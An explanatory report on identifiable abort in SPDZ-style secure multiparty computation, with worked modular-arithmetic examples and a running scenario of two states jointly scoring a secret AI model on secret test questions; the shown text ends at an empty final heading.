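# Identifiable abort in SPDZ-style secure multiparty computation

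## Joint computation between parties who do not trust each other

Secure multiparty computation (MPC) is a family of cryptographic methods that let several parties compute a function of their secret inputs and learn only the output. SPDZ, a protocol from 2012 with many descendants, does this even when all parties but one cheat. A cheater cannot make the others accept a false result, but it can stop the run, and SPDZ gives the others no way to tell who stopped it. Some later protocols add "identifiable abort", which means that if the run fails, the honest parties agree on at least one party that cheated.

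Suppose that State A has trained an AI model and keeps secret its weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. State B has written a set of test questions and keeps those secret too, since a developer who saw them could train a model to pass. Both states want to know the model's score. They agree to compute it together with MPC, but the run stops before either state has the score. Each state says the other stopped it, and a third government that hears both statements has no evidence to decide between them.

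### What secure computation guarantees

The usual definition of security starts from an imaginary helper whom nobody can corrupt. State A would give this helper its weights and State B its questions, and the helper would run the test, tell both states the score and forget the rest. Cohen and Lindell (2016) explain in *Fairness Versus Guaranteed Output Delivery in Secure Multiparty Computation* that a protocol counts as secure if an adversary who controls the corrupt parties can do no more harm in the real run than in the imagined one. This definition implies privacy and correctness, and it also implies that a cheater must choose its input without knowing anyone else's.

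Cohen and Lindell note that even with a perfect helper, a party can refuse to take part, enter a different input from the one it promised, or stop before the end. State A could therefore submit the weights of a less dangerous model, and MPC alone would not detect the swap. MPC also does not limit what the output reveals. If two people compute their average salary, for example, each can work out what the other earns.

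### Splitting a secret into shares

SPDZ and its relatives use additive secret sharing, which splits every secret value into shares so that no party holds the whole value. The documentation of Sharemind, an MPC system, gives an example modulo 100, where only the last two digits of a sum count. A user aged 25 picks two random numbers, 57 and 13, and chooses a third so that all three add up to 25. Since 25 − 57 − 13 is −45, which equals 55 modulo 100, the third share is 55. Three computers get one share each. Someone who sees only 57 and 13 learns nothing about the age, because the missing share could be any number from 0 to 99 and each would give a different age.

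The computers can add two secrets without rebuilding either. Say a second user, aged 33, splits her age into 80, 21 and 32. Each computer adds its two shares modulo 100, which gives 37, 34 and 87. These add up to 158, which is 58 modulo 100, the sum of the two ages. Multiplication takes more work and requires the computers to exchange messages.

If the second computer in this example cheats by reporting 35 instead of 34, the sum comes out as 59, and the other computers cannot detect the error from the arithmetic alone (SPDZ attaches a secret tag to each value to catch this). If it reports nothing, the other two have only 37 and 87 and know no more about the sum than they did at the start. Lecture notes from MIT classify additive sharing as an "n-out-of-n" scheme, meaning that every share is needed to rebuild the secret. This keeps the secret safe even if all parties but one pool their shares,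 but it also lets any party block the result by withholding its share.

### How parties cheat, and how many of them

Cryptographers classify adversaries by what they are willing to do. A semi-honest party follows the protocol but tries to learn the others' inputs from what it receives. A fail-stop party also follows the protocol, except that it may halt early. A malicious party may do anything: send false values, send different values to different parties, or go silent when that benefits it most. Rival states would have to plan for malicious behaviour, but a fail-stop party is enough to cause the broken run between State A and State B.

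The possible guarantees also depend on how many parties are corrupt. With an honest majority and a broadcast channel, which ensures that everyone receives the same message, the parties can compute any function and the cheaters cannot stop them. The protocol can use secret sharing in which any majority of the shares is enough to reconstruct a value, so the honest parties can continue if others drop out. If half or more of the parties may be corrupt, this guarantee no longer holds for every function.

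With two parties, an honest majority means both are honest, in which case they hardly need the cryptography. If one may cheat, no sharing scheme can both protect State A's weights and prevent State A from blocking the computation. If State B could finish with only its own share, it could do so from the start, and the weights would have no protection. If State B cannot finish alone, State A can stop the computation by refusing to take part.

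### Cleve's theorem and the last useful message

Two parties lose fairness, the guarantee that if the cheater learns the output, the honest party does too. *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* (Cleve, 1986) proves this for a simple task, in which two parties exchange messages to agree on a random bit, as if tossing a coin over the telephone. In any such protocol, one party can push the other's result away from fifty-fifty just by quitting at a well-chosen moment.

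The argument is based on each party's fallback bit, which is the bit it would output if the other party stopped sending messages at a given round. Before any messages are sent, the two fallback bits are independent, so they match only by chance. By the end, they must match more often than chance for the parties to have agreed on anything. The rate of matching therefore rises at some point in between, and around that point one party's fallback bit contains information that the other's does not yet reflect. That party can look at its own bit and then either quit at once or send one more message first, whichever biases the other party's output in the direction it wants.

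For a protocol with r rounds whose two results agree with probability at least ½ + ε, Cleve lists 4r + 1 quitting strategies of this kind and shows that the biases they cause average at least ε/(4r + 1). At least one strategy must therefore cause a bias that large. If the honest parties always agree, ε is ½, and some strategy biases a ten-round protocol by at least 1.2 percentage points. With a thousand rounds, the bound drops to about 0.012 points. The bound shrinks only in proportion to the number of rounds, whereas cryptographers normally ask for chances of failure that shrink far faster. Stronger encryption does not help, since the quitter breaks no encryption. The theorem extends to larger groups because the parties can be divided into two equal camps, with each camp treated as one party, so the same attack works whenever half of the parties are corrupt.

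A method for computing every function fairly could also toss fair coins, which is impossible, so no such method exists. *Towards Characterizing Complete Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation* (Asharov, 2014) explains the intuition. The parties start with no knowledge of the output and end with full knowledge, and they cannot exchange information at the same instant, so at some point one of them seems bound to know more than the other. In the test score example, suppose the score is 58, State A holds the share 71, and State B holds the share 87. If State A sends its share first, State B can add the two shares modulo 100, get the score, and stop communicating. State A is left with only 71, from which it can learn nothing about the score. Releasing the shares a little at a time would make the last useful message smaller, but one state would still have to send it.

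Some functions can be computed fairly even though the theorem rules out fairness in general. *Complete Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation* (Gordon, Hazay and colleagues, 2008) found nontrivial examples, such as determining which of two numbers is greater, after two decades in which most cryptographers had assumed there were none. Asharov later showed that when one party has 31 possible inputs and the other has 30, more than 99.999% of yes-or-no functions allow a fair protocol. These results are little help to the two states, because they concern functions with a fixed, finite set of possible inputs, and the possible weights of a large model are too numerous to count in practice. Asharov left open what happens when the set of inputs grows with the level of security. Letting only one state receive the score would remove the need for fairness, but in the case described here both states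 want the result.

### Grades of failure

If a run between two parties can always fail, it matters how it fails. *Minimizing Setup in Broadcast-Optimal Two Round MPC*, by Damgård, Ravi and colleagues, briefly defines most of the grades below. Publicly identifiable abort comes from a separate line of work. The last column shows what each grade means for a run that State A halts while State B is honest.

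| Grade | Guarantee | What State B is left with |
|---|---|---|
| Selective abort | Each honest party gets the right output or aborts; some may get it while others do not | No score |
| Unanimous abort | Either all honest parties get the output or all of them abort | No score |
| Identifiable abort | As above, and on an abort all honest parties name the same corrupt party | No score, and the knowledge that State A cheated |
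| Publicly identifiable abort | As above, and anyone can check the accusation from a public record | No score, and evidence for third parties |
| Fairness | If the cheaters learn the output, the honest parties do too | Possibly no score, but then State A has none either |
| Robustness (guaranteed output delivery) | Honest parties always get the output | A score of some kind |

Selective abort is the weakest grade of security and robustness the strongest, but Damgård and colleagues point out that neither fairness nor identifiable abort implies the other. A fair protocol can fail without identifying a cheater, and a protocol that identifies the cheater may still let it learn the output.

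With only two parties, several rows become equivalent. Selective and unanimous abort are the same because there is only one honest party, so "all honest parties" always agree. Fairness and robustness are also equivalent. Cohen and Lindell explain that when the other party quits, the honest party can finish alone, using a default value for the missing input. Robustness in this sense can mean little in practice. If State A quit, State B could run its questions on a stand-in model and would formally have its output, but it would learn nothing about State A's model.

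Identifiable abort itself is the most interesting row. Ishai, Ostrovsky and Zikas, in *Secure Multi-Party Computation with Identifiable Abort*, start from the complaint that in the fast protocols for a dishonest majority, SPDZ included, a single malicious party can force an abort and nobody will even accuse it. Naming the culprit discourages this, and in a larger group the others can expel the cheater and start again. Baum, Melissaris and colleagues, in *Cheater Identification on a Budget*, call it the next best property once fairness is out of reach. Between two states the benefit is much thinner. If State B expels State A there is no one left to compute with, and State B needs no protocol to tell it who cheated, because it knows that it did not do so itself. (Even that inference leans on the usual assumption that every message sent arrives on time. On a real line between two countries,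 a cut cable and a sulking opponent look alike.)

State B cannot prove to anyone else that the other state cheated. Asharov and Orlandi describe this problem in *Calling out Cheaters*: the victim knows that the other party cheated, but an outsider cannot rule out that the victim fabricated the messages to frame an innocent party. They propose a certificate of cheating that any third party can check and that nobody can forge against an honest party. For the two states, then, only publicly verifiable identifiable abort would make a difference.

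### Commitments, signatures, MACs and broadcast

Protocols that identify a cheater rely on a few standard tools. One is the commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The other parties cannot see the value inside ("hiding"), and the party that made the commitment cannot change the value later ("binding"). Commitments do not restore fairness, because nothing forces that party to open the envelope.

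A message authentication code, or MAC, is a short tag that the sender computes from a message and a secret key. Anyone who holds the key can check that the message has not changed in transit. In an ordinary two-party MAC, both parties hold the same key and either could have produced the tag, so it cannot prove to a judge which of them did. A digital signature uses a private key, which only the signer holds, and a published key, which anyone can use to verify the signature. Cramer and Kohl, in *Introduction to Secure Multiparty Computation*, therefore say that MACs provide authenticity while signatures provide non-repudiation, meaning that the signer cannot later deny having signed the message.

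Asharov and Orlandi explain why it is not enough for the two states to sign everything they send and let the third government read the file. A cheater who sees that its next message will incriminate it can withhold that message, leaving the victim suspicious but without signed evidence. The victim may also have to reveal its own keys or inputs to show that the other side's messages were wrong. In that case, State B would have to publish its test questions to prove that State A had sabotaged the test.

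Broadcast, the last of the tools, is a channel on which every party receives the same message and knows that the others did. Without it, a cheater could tell different parties different things, and they would then blame different culprits. Cohen and Lindell prove that once a third or more of the parties may be corrupt, identifiable abort is impossible in general without broadcast. Parties can get such a channel by physical means or from an outside service such as a blockchain, though Damgård and colleagues note that this is usually expensive or slow. Two states that talk only to each other don't need broadcast, because each message already reaches everyone in the run. They do need it when the third government has to see the messages too. A bulletin board, which is a lasting public form of broadcast, can then show that a message is missing, which signatures cannot do. If the rules require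 State A to post by noon and the board is empty at noon, everyone can see the gap. The board does not show whether State A withheld the message or somebody kept it from reaching the board.

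## Why SPDZ detects cheating but cannot name the cheater

SPDZ uses MACs and commitments to test a total to which every party contributes. If the total is wrong, the honest parties know that somebody cheated, but they can't tell who, because the total would be wrong in the same way whichever party cheated. Damgård, Pastro and colleagues introduced SPDZ in *Multiparty Computation from Somewhat Homomorphic Encryption*. They divide a run into two phases. In the offline phase, the parties prepare random numbers in bulk, before they know their inputs or even which function they will compute. In the online phase, they use up these numbers to compute on the real inputs, with arithmetic that is faster than encryption. The arithmetic is modulo a large prime, typically 64 bits or more, but the examples below use 101.

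### Preparing authenticated triples

SPDZ represents each secret value x as two sets of shares. One set adds up to x, and the other adds up to the MAC on x, which is αx, where α is a random number called the global key. Party i holds a share xᵢ of the value, a share γᵢ of its MAC and a share αᵢ of the key. No party knows α, so none can compute the correct MAC for a different value.

The parties spend most of the offline phase making multiplication triples. A triple consists of random numbers a and b and their product c = ab. The parties hold all three as shares with MACs, and no party knows the numbers themselves. To make a triple, each party picks its own random aᵢ and bᵢ, encrypts them under a common public key and broadcasts the ciphertexts. The encryption is "somewhat homomorphic", which means that anyone can add encrypted numbers, and multiply them a limited number of times, without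 decrypting them. The parties add up the encrypted aᵢ and bᵢ separately to get encryptions of a and b, then multiply these to get an encryption of ab.

They then turn this encryption into shares. Each party adds an encrypted random mask fᵢ, and together the parties decrypt only the masked product, ab + f, where f is the sum of the masks. The first party's share of c is this number minus its own mask, and every other party's share is −fᵢ. The masks cancel, so the shares add up to ab. The parties make the MAC shares in the same way, after multiplying by an encryption of α. One ciphertext holds many values (about 12,000 in one setting that Damgård and colleagues give), so the parties make triples in large batches.

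Each party must also prove that it knows the numbers inside its ciphertexts and that they are not too large, without revealing them. A failed proof identifies the cheater, since everyone can see whose proof it was. The joint decryption has no such proof, so a cheater can shift the decrypted number by any amount it chooses. The triple then satisfies c = ab + Δ for some error Δ. Damgård and colleagues accept this weakness because a later check catches the error.

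That check uses up a second triple f, g, h, where h should equal fg, and is known as "sacrificing". The parties first draw a random number t. They open d = ta − f and e = b − g, which reveal nothing about a and b because f and g are random. From their shares they then compute

tc − h − ef − dg − de = t(c − ab) − (h − fg)

and open the result. If both triples are correct, it is zero. If c is off by 7 and h by 2, it is 7t − 2, which is zero for only one value of t, and the cheater had to settle on its errors before t existed. If the result is not zero, the parties abort. They know that one of the two triples is bad or that someone lied while opening the numbers, and they know nothing about who did it.

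### Computing on the shares

To enter an input x, a party takes an unused random value r from the offline phase. The others send it their shares of r, so that it alone learns r, and it broadcasts ε = x − r. To add ε to the shared r, party 1 adds ε to its share of the value, and each party i adds αᵢε to its share of the MAC. Spini and Fehr (2016) point out in *Cheater Detection in SPDZ Multiparty Computation* that no ε is wrong in itself, because each one corresponds to some possible input. A party can still cheat at this step by sending different values of ε to different parties.

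Addition still needs no messages, because the parties can add their MAC shares just as they add their shares of the values, since αx + αy = α(x + y). Multiplying by a public number needs no messages either.

To multiply x and y, the parties take a fresh triple and open ε = x − a and δ = y − b. Since x = a + ε and y = b + δ,

xy = (a + ε)(b + δ) = c + εb + δa + εδ.

Every term on the right is either public or a shared value times a public number, so each party can compute its share of xy alone. Take x = 17 and y = 5, with a = 30, b = 50 and c = 86 (1,500 modulo 101). The parties open ε = −13 and δ = −45, which are 88 and 56 modulo 101. The formula gives 86 − 650 − 1,350 + 585 = −1,329, which is 85 modulo 101 and matches 17 × 5. An observer who sees 88 learns nothing about x, because a could be anything. The parties can use each triple only once, because if they masked a second value with the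 same a, the difference between the two opened numbers would be the difference between the two secrets.

To open a value, the parties normally send their shares to one of them, which Spini and Fehr call the "king player". It adds up the shares and sends back the sum. This takes fewer messages than having each party send its share to all the others. Nobody checks the sum yet, so the parties continue computing with values that may be wrong, and cheating in the first multiplication may be detected only at the end.

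### The MAC check in numbers

Suppose that three parties hold x = 17 and open it, but that the opened value x′ may differ from x. Each party computes a check value from numbers it already has:

σᵢ = γᵢ − αᵢx′

The γᵢ add up to αx and the αᵢ to α, so the σᵢ add up to αx − αx′. This sum is zero if x′ = x, and otherwise it is −α times the error in x′. The table shows an honest run and one in which party 3 opens 19 instead of 18, which makes x′ 18 instead of 17.

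| | Party 1 | Party 2 | Party 3 | Sum modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of x | 40 | 60 | 18 | 17 |
| Share of α | 5 | 90 | 29 | 23 |
| Share of αx | 12 | 70 | 6 | 88 |
| σᵢ in the honest run | 28 | 55 | 18 | 0 |
| σᵢ when party 3 opens 19 | 23 | 66 | 90 | 78 |

In the second run, party 1 computes 12 − 5 × 18 = −78, which is 23 modulo 101, and the others do the same with their own numbers. The total is 78, which equals −23 modulo 101, or −α × 1. The total is always zero when all parties follow the protocol, so a total of 78 proves that somebody departed from it or that somebody's computer made a mistake, which looks the same.

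The failed check does not show who cheated. The honest parties' σᵢ changed too, because everyone computes with the same false x′. If party 1 had opened 41 instead of 40 and party 3 had been honest, x′ would still have been 18 and the check values would still have been 23, 66 and 90. The opened shares don't identify the cheater either. Party 1 knows that its 40 was right and party 2 knows that its 60 was right, but each can only suspect the other two parties. Party 3 will say that its 19 was right, and nobody can refute it.

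Spini and Fehr leave the two-party case aside because the honest party there knows who cheated. The third government, however, could not identify the cheater from the numbers. If State A and State B ran SPDZ and gave it both opened shares and both check values, it would see two numbers with the wrong total, and that total would be the same whichever state had lied by that amount.

A party can also lie about its check value. In the honest run, party 3 could report 50 instead of 18. The total would be 32 and the check would fail, although x′ was correct. A failed check therefore doesn't prove that the opened value was wrong.

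To pass the check after opening 19, party 3 would have to report 12 instead of 90, since 23 + 66 + 12 = 101. It could work this out if it saw the other two check values first. The parties therefore commit to their check values before anyone opens them, so party 3 can only guess α, with a 1 in 101 chance of being right. With a 64-bit prime, the chance is about 1 in 18 quintillion.

A real run opens many values, and checking them one by one would be slow. After opening them, the parties instead draw a random number e, multiply the first value by e, the second by e² and so on, and check only the sum. Spini and Fehr show that an error among t opened values cancels out in this sum with a probability of at most t divided by the prime. For a million values and a 64-bit prime, that bound is about 1 in 18 trillion. Because the parties check only the sum, the honest ones cannot tell from a failed check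 which value was wrong.

In the 2012 version, the parties commit to their combined MAC shares, then open α and verify the MAC directly. They commit before opening α because anyone who knows α can forge a MAC. To change a value by 1, a party adds α to its share of the MAC. Later versions use the σᵢ instead, which keeps α secret after a successful check, so the parties can go on using the same key.

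### Ways to stop a run without a name

According to Spini and Fehr, a dishonest party can sabotage the online phase during input sharing, multiplication and output. It can also sabotage the offline phase and the check itself.

| What the cheater does | What the honest parties find |
|---|---|
| Opens a false share of an input mask, a multiplication or the output | The check values do not add up to zero |
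| As king player, announces a false sum or tells different parties different sums | The same, and the king player can blame a sender |
| Spoils a triple during joint decryption | The sacrifice does not give zero |
| Reports a false σᵢ | The check values do not add up to zero, although every opened value was right |
| Goes silent | A message is missing, and only the intended recipient may know it |
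| Withholds its last message after receiving everyone else's output shares | No output, while the cheater has it |

The king player can create a dispute that the other parties cannot settle. Suppose it announces a wrong sum and claims that party 2 sent it a wrong share, while party 2 says it sent the right one. The share travelled over a private channel, so the other parties have only these two claims. Spini and Fehr observe that even a record of what party 2's share should have been would not settle the dispute, because the disagreement is about what party 2 sent.

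A cheater comes closest to being identified when it fails to send a message, but only if the missing message is a broadcast. Most SPDZ messages go to a single recipient, who may say that nothing arrived while the sender says it sent the message on time. Spini and Fehr note that even where SPDZ calls for broadcast, the parties can instead compare what they received and abort if it differs. This protects the result but leaves no agreed record of who sent what.

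A cheater can keep the output for itself without going silent. Suppose that x = 17 in the table is the final output. Party 3 receives 40 and 60, adds its true share of 18, and learns the result. It then sends 19 to the others. They compute 18 and their check fails, but party 3 can report a failure just as they do.

The honest parties can start again, but the cheater is still among them and can make the next run fail too. Spini and Fehr add that if the cheaters learned the output of the failed run, they can choose new inputs based on it.

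### What the single total saves

Before SPDZ, the fastest protocols of this kind authenticated every share separately. Each of the n parties had its own key, so each of the n shares needed n MACs, and the work for one multiplication grew with the square of the number of parties. A later section explains how such pairwise MACs can expose a cheater. Damgård and colleagues instead put one MAC on the value itself, under one key shared among all parties, so each party holds a single MAC share regardless of the number of parties. This reduced the total online work for a computation with |C| steps from the order of n²·|C| to n·|C| + n³. With ten parties and a million steps, that is about 10 million operations instead of 100 million, ignoring constant factors.

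The amount of prepared data that SPDZ gives each party is provably within a constant factor of the minimum. Any protocol with an offline phase that can compute every function up to a given size, and stay secure even if all but one party cheat, must give each party an amount of prepared data that grows in proportion to that size.

In a footnote, Damgård and colleagues say that their protocol does not identify cheaters, that the standard definition of security does not require it to, and that they did not know how to add identification while keeping the complexity linear in the number of parties, n. Rivinius explains in *MPC with Publicly Identifiable Abort from Pseudorandomness and Homomorphic Encryption* that SPDZ verifies the value, whereas protocols with identifiable abort verify each share. Giving up identification to avoid a factor of n looks less worthwhile for two states than for a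 large group, because with two parties that factor is only two.

### Why the parties cannot publish their shares and keys

If the honest parties published all their numbers after a failed check to find the false one, they would reveal their secrets. In the multiplication above, everyone has seen ε = 88. If the parties publish their shares of a, everyone can compute a = 30 and then x = 30 + 88 = 118, which is 17 modulo 101. If State A published its shares of the triples to prove its good faith, State B could add its own shares and recover the model's weights from the opened differences, without publishing anything itself.

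Publishing the shares would not expose the cheater either. Suppose all three parties in the example publish their shares of x, α and αx, and party 3 still gives its share of x as 19. The published shares then give x = 18 and α = 23. The MAC should be 18 × 23 = 414, or 10 modulo 101, but the published MAC shares add up to 88, so at least one of the nine published numbers is wrong. The numbers would be consistent if party 3's share of x were 18, but also if party 1's were 39 or party 2's were 59, and the check gives no reason to prefer one correction to another.

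Publishing the shares of α would also let anyone forge MACs on all the remaining values. A failed check can reveal the key even without help from the honest parties. Party 3 knows that its error was 1, so when it sees a total of 78 it knows that α is −78, which is 23. MP-SPDZ's *Security Fixes*, part of the documentation of a widely used implementation, therefore says that the parties should not reuse a key after a failed check. *Rushing at SPDZ* (Kyster, Nielsen and colleagues, 2025) found that leaks of this kind are a practical danger in programs that run several checks at once. Spini and Fehr avoid the leak in their version by multiplying the total by a secret random number before anyone sees it, so the parties learn only whether the total was zero.

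To find the false share, the parties need a record that fixed each party's share before the dispute. The offline phase already provides one, because each party broadcasts encryptions that commit it to its shares. SPDZ never checks these encryptions again. Spini and Fehr do, but only as a last resort, because the number of cryptographic operations then grows with the size of the whole computation.

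## What has been proved possible and impossible

Whether a protocol can identify a cheater depends on what the parties have besides private channels to each other, such as a broadcast channel, registered signature keys or a trusted source of random numbers. For many combinations of these resources, cryptographers have proved whether identification is possible. Each proof assumes a certain kind of network and a limit on the number of corrupt parties, and these assumptions determine whether it applies to two states.

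### The definition

Cryptographers describe the imaginary helper from the start of this report as a short program called an ideal functionality. The program lists what the helper accepts from each party, what it returns, and what it lets an adversary do. In 2014, Ishai and colleagues defined identifiable abort by adding one instruction to the program for any task. The adversary may send the helper the command "abort" with the name of a party. If that party is corrupt, the helper sends "abort" and the name to every honest party. If the party is honest, the helper ignores the command. In a more general version, the helper sends every honest party the same set of names, which must include at least one party and only corrupt ones.

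An adversary can therefore no longer stop the run anonymously or blame an honest party. It can still send the command after the corrupt parties have received their output. If it controls five parties, it can choose which one to name, and the other four stay unidentified. The helper deals only with the parties in the run, so an outsider gets nothing from it.

A real protocol has no helper. To prove that it is as secure as one with a helper, a cryptographer constructs a simulator, an algorithm that interacts only with the helper and is given only what the corrupt parties are allowed to know. From this it must generate all the messages that the honest parties would have sent. Suppose State B is corrupt and the score is 58. The simulator has State B's questions and the number 58 but not State A's weights, and it must produce a conversation that nobody can tell from a real one. If it succeeds,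 the real conversation revealed nothing about the weights beyond what the score reveals, since someone without the weights could have written it. If State B can make the real run abort, the simulator must also be able to make the run with the helper abort in the same way, and the helper allows this only if the simulator names a corrupt party.

The proof is "computational" if no one with realistic computing power can tell the two conversations apart, and "unconditional" if even someone with unlimited computing power can't.

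### Why tools for two parties are not enough

Computationally secure protocols with identifiable abort are as old as the field. *Secure Multiparty Computation with Identifiable Abort via Vindicating Release* (Cohen, Doerner et al.) traces them to a method that Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson published in 1987. Each party commits to its input and random tape, then broadcasts every message with a zero-knowledge proof that the message is the one the protocol requires. The proof does not reveal the input, and a failed proof identifies its sender as a cheater.

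Unconditional protocols are harder to get. Their usual building block is oblivious transfer, in which a sender enters two messages and a receiver gets the one it chooses. The receiver learns nothing about the other message, and the sender does not learn the receiver's choice. Kilian showed in 1988 that parties with an ideal box for oblivious transfer can compute any function with unconditional security with abort.

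Ishai, Ostrovsky and Seyalioglu proved in *Identifying Cheaters without an Honest Majority* (2012) that such protocols cannot in general achieve identifiable abort when most parties may be corrupt, even with a broadcast channel and an ideal functionality for any two-party task.

The intuition is the same as in the king player's dispute with party 2. If parties 1 and 2 use a box and then disagree about what went into it, party 3 cannot tell which of them is lying, however much computing power it has, because it never saw the inputs. Broadcast only makes both accusations public. The theorem also covers protocols that use many boxes and compare the results. It applies to pairwise MACs too, and Baum and colleagues conclude from it that these MACs alone cannot let the parties agree on who cheated when an opening fails.

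How many parties would a box have to connect? Brandt (2021), in *Tight Setup Bounds for Identifiable Abort*, gives an exact answer for n parties of whom h are honest. If they have broadcast, the box must connect

min(n, ⌊n/h⌋ + ⌊(n − 1)/h⌋ − 1)

parties, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With one party fewer, they cannot even build a commitment. For a group of ten, the formula gives:

| Honest parties | Parties that the box must connect |
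|---|---|
| 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 |
| 1 | 10 |

Oblivious transfer is enough if half the parties are honest. SPDZ is meant to protect even a single honest party, and this requires a primitive that involves all the parties. *Constructing Secure Multi-Party Computation with Identifiable Abort* (Brandt, Maier and colleagues, 2020) shows that primitives involving fewer parties are not enough, even for computational security.

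### Two ways around the 2012 theorem

In 2014, Ishai and colleagues found two ways around the theorem. In one, a trusted source deals related random strings to all the parties at once, along with signatures that a cheater cannot forge even with unlimited computing power. Each party has its own secret key for checking these signatures, and a cheater cannot make a signature that some honest parties accept and others reject. These strings let the parties compute any function with unconditional identifiable abort.

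The other way keeps oblivious transfer but replaces the ideal box, which leaves nothing to inspect, with a real protocol. Each party in the protocol computes its messages from its input and random tape. If the parties commit to their tapes beforehand and broadcast their messages encrypted, everyone can later recompute what each party should have sent. The parties only need to run the oblivious transfer program, whereas the 1987 method requires them to prove statements about its code. This approach does not conflict with Brandt's bound, because the protocol also uses a random string that all the parties can see.

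Security is then only computational, and the oblivious transfer protocol must be "adaptively" secure, meaning it withstands an adversary who chooses whom to corrupt during the run. The simulator needs this property because, when the honest parties open their tapes after an abort, it must produce tapes that match the messages it made up earlier.

Cohen, Doerner and colleagues later removed the need for adaptive security. They use an ideal oblivious transfer box that all the other parties listen to, and the sender can later open both of its messages to everyone. Copies of this box are enough to compute any function with identifiable abort. Ordinary two-party boxes are not enough, so the 2012 impossibility result depends on the other parties being unable to observe the transfer.

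### Agreement on a name requires broadcast

Cohen and Lindell prove that identifiable abort requires broadcast. Their proof relies on a classical theorem that parties with only private channels and no prior setup can simulate a broadcast channel only if fewer than a third of them are corrupt.

No protocol can compute every task with identifiable abort over private lines once a third of the parties may be corrupt, because the parties could use it to build broadcast, which the classical theorem rules out in that setting. Broadcast is itself a task, in which one party enters a message and everyone receives it. If the parties ran the protocol on this task and it succeeded, they would all have the same message. If it failed, the honest parties would all name the same cheater. They would settle on a default message if the cheater was the sender, and otherwise exclude the cheater and start again.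 The failed run would do no harm even if it revealed the message, because the message was meant for everyone. Each failure removes a cheater, so the parties would eventually complete the broadcast.

Registered keys remove this obstacle. In a public-key infrastructure, all parties know each other's public signature keys from the start, so they can simulate broadcast against any number of cheaters. However, Kondi and Ravi point out in *Separating Broadcast from Cheater Identification* that this is slow. Without randomness, a broadcast that withstands t cheaters takes t + 1 rounds, so ten parties need nine rounds per broadcast to withstand eight cheaters.

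### Certificates without agreement

Kondi and Ravi asked whether parties could avoid broadcast by giving up agreement. Some honest parties may then get the output while others abort, and those that abort may name different cheaters. In return, each party that aborts must hold a certificate that convinces an outside auditor. For two states this would be a good trade, since they need to convince an outsider and don't need agreement.

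The basic tool is a weaker form of broadcast. Each honest party ends up with either the message and the sender's signature, a certificate that the sender was silent, or a certificate that the sender cheated. The protocol must prevent anyone from forging a message from an honest sender or obtaining a certificate against one. Kondi and Ravi call the protection against false certificates, or framing, "defamation-freeness".

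If a majority is honest, two rounds are enough to broadcast a message or prove that the sender cheated or was silent. The sender signs its message and sends it to everyone. Each party then signs and forwards what it received, or signs a statement that nothing arrived. Two different messages with the sender's signature prove that it cheated. If at most t parties are corrupt, t + 1 signed statements that nothing arrived prove that the sender was silent, because at least one of them comes from an honest party. With five parties, at most two of them corrupt, this takes three statements. Kondi and Ravi keep the two kinds of proof separate so that users can punish silence less harshly, since a network fault may have caused it.

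The protocol assumes registered keys and a synchronous network, in which every message arrives before the next round begins. Kondi and Ravi also extend it to whole computations, turning any honest-majority protocol with identifiable abort and r rounds of broadcast into one that produces certificates and uses 2(r + 1) rounds of private messages.

If half or more of the parties may be corrupt, no such protocol exists over private lines, even with registered keys and an unlimited number of rounds. A two-party example shows why. Suppose State B must send a message to State A.

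- If State B is corrupt and sends nothing, State A is honest and must still end up with a signed message or a certificate.
- If State B is honest, a corrupt State A can ignore everything that State B sends and otherwise follow the protocol. It then ends up with the same thing as before, because it runs the same program on the same empty inbox.

The definition forbids State A from ending up with either a certificate, which would frame an honest state, or a signed message, which would be a forgery. The cheater in this argument only ignores or withholds messages, so the result holds even for fail-stop parties.

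The parties can still use registered keys to imitate ordinary broadcast against any number of cheaters. If the sender is silent, ordinary broadcast lets them settle on a default message that nobody has to sign, so they agree among themselves but have nothing to show an auditor. The impossibility also depends on the lines being private. If State B had to post its message on a board that the auditor could read, the auditor could tell the two cases apart.

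### Rounds and slow networks

Two papers examine how many rounds these guarantees require. *On the Round Complexity of Dishonest-Majority MPC* (Cohen, Collins and colleagues, 2026) covers protocols that use private lines. *Putting the OPTI in Round Optimal IA-MPC in the Plain Model* (Kondi, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) covers the "plain model", in which the parties have no registered keys or other setup.

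| Assumptions | Guarantee | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Private lines; the number of corrupt parties grows with the group | Unanimous abort | No fixed number of rounds is enough for groups of every size |
| Private lines, registered keys, oblivious transfer and verifiable random functions; any constant fraction corrupt | Unanimous abort | A constant number of rounds is enough on average |
| Private lines; the honest fraction shrinks towards zero as the group grows | Identifiable abort | No constant number of rounds is enough, even on average |
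| Plain model; fewer than a third corrupt | Identifiable abort | Two rounds are enough |
| Plain model; a third or more corrupt | Selective identifiable abort | At least three rounds |

A verifiable random function produces random-looking numbers that its owner can prove correct. Selective identifiable abort gives each honest party either the output or the name of a cheater, but different parties may get different names. The three-round minimum applies to proofs whose simulator never rewinds the adversary to try again.

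If all but one party may be corrupt, as in SPDZ, the number of rounds needed for identifiable abort over private channels must grow with the number of parties. This has no practical effect for two states, because the number of parties stays fixed. The results on unanimous and identifiable abort don't show that naming a cheater takes more rounds than agreeing to stop, because they assume different numbers of cheaters.

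Slow networks are a more serious problem for them. In an asynchronous network, a message may take any amount of time to arrive, so a waiting party cannot tell a silent sender from a slow one. Kondi and Ravi therefore consider it meaningless to certify silence in such a network. Two states would have to agree on deadlines and treat a late message as missing, whatever caused the delay.

Asynchronous protocols, which have no deadlines, tolerate fewer than a third of the parties being corrupt if they must always deliver an output, and they may leave out the inputs of some honest parties. *Asynchronous MPC with Abort* (Appan, Heath and Ren, 2026) shows that allowing aborts, as usually defined, improves neither limit. The paper therefore relaxes the definition of correctness, so that the protocol has to deliver the right output only if everyone is honest and at most A parties are slow. Selective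 abort is then possible with t corrupt parties out of n, for any t below n, but only if A is less than (n − t)/2. For two states, one of which may cheat, A must be less than ½, so neither state may be slow.

Appan and colleagues define identifiable abort for asynchronous networks and show that parties can achieve it along with fairness. Two parties cannot achieve both in general, because Cleve's theorem rules out fairness for them.

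If a party signs two contradictory messages, those messages prove that it cheated, however late they arrive. *Accountable Asynchronous Multi-Party Computation* (Civit and Guerraoui, 2026) presents a protocol that aims to detect cheaters after they have done damage. It starts from a known limit on networks with no deadline for delivering messages. A protocol that can continue without t of its n parties cannot guarantee correct results for many tasks once n − 2t parties are corrupt. With ten parties and t = 3, four corrupt parties are enough.

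### Two parties and an outside judge

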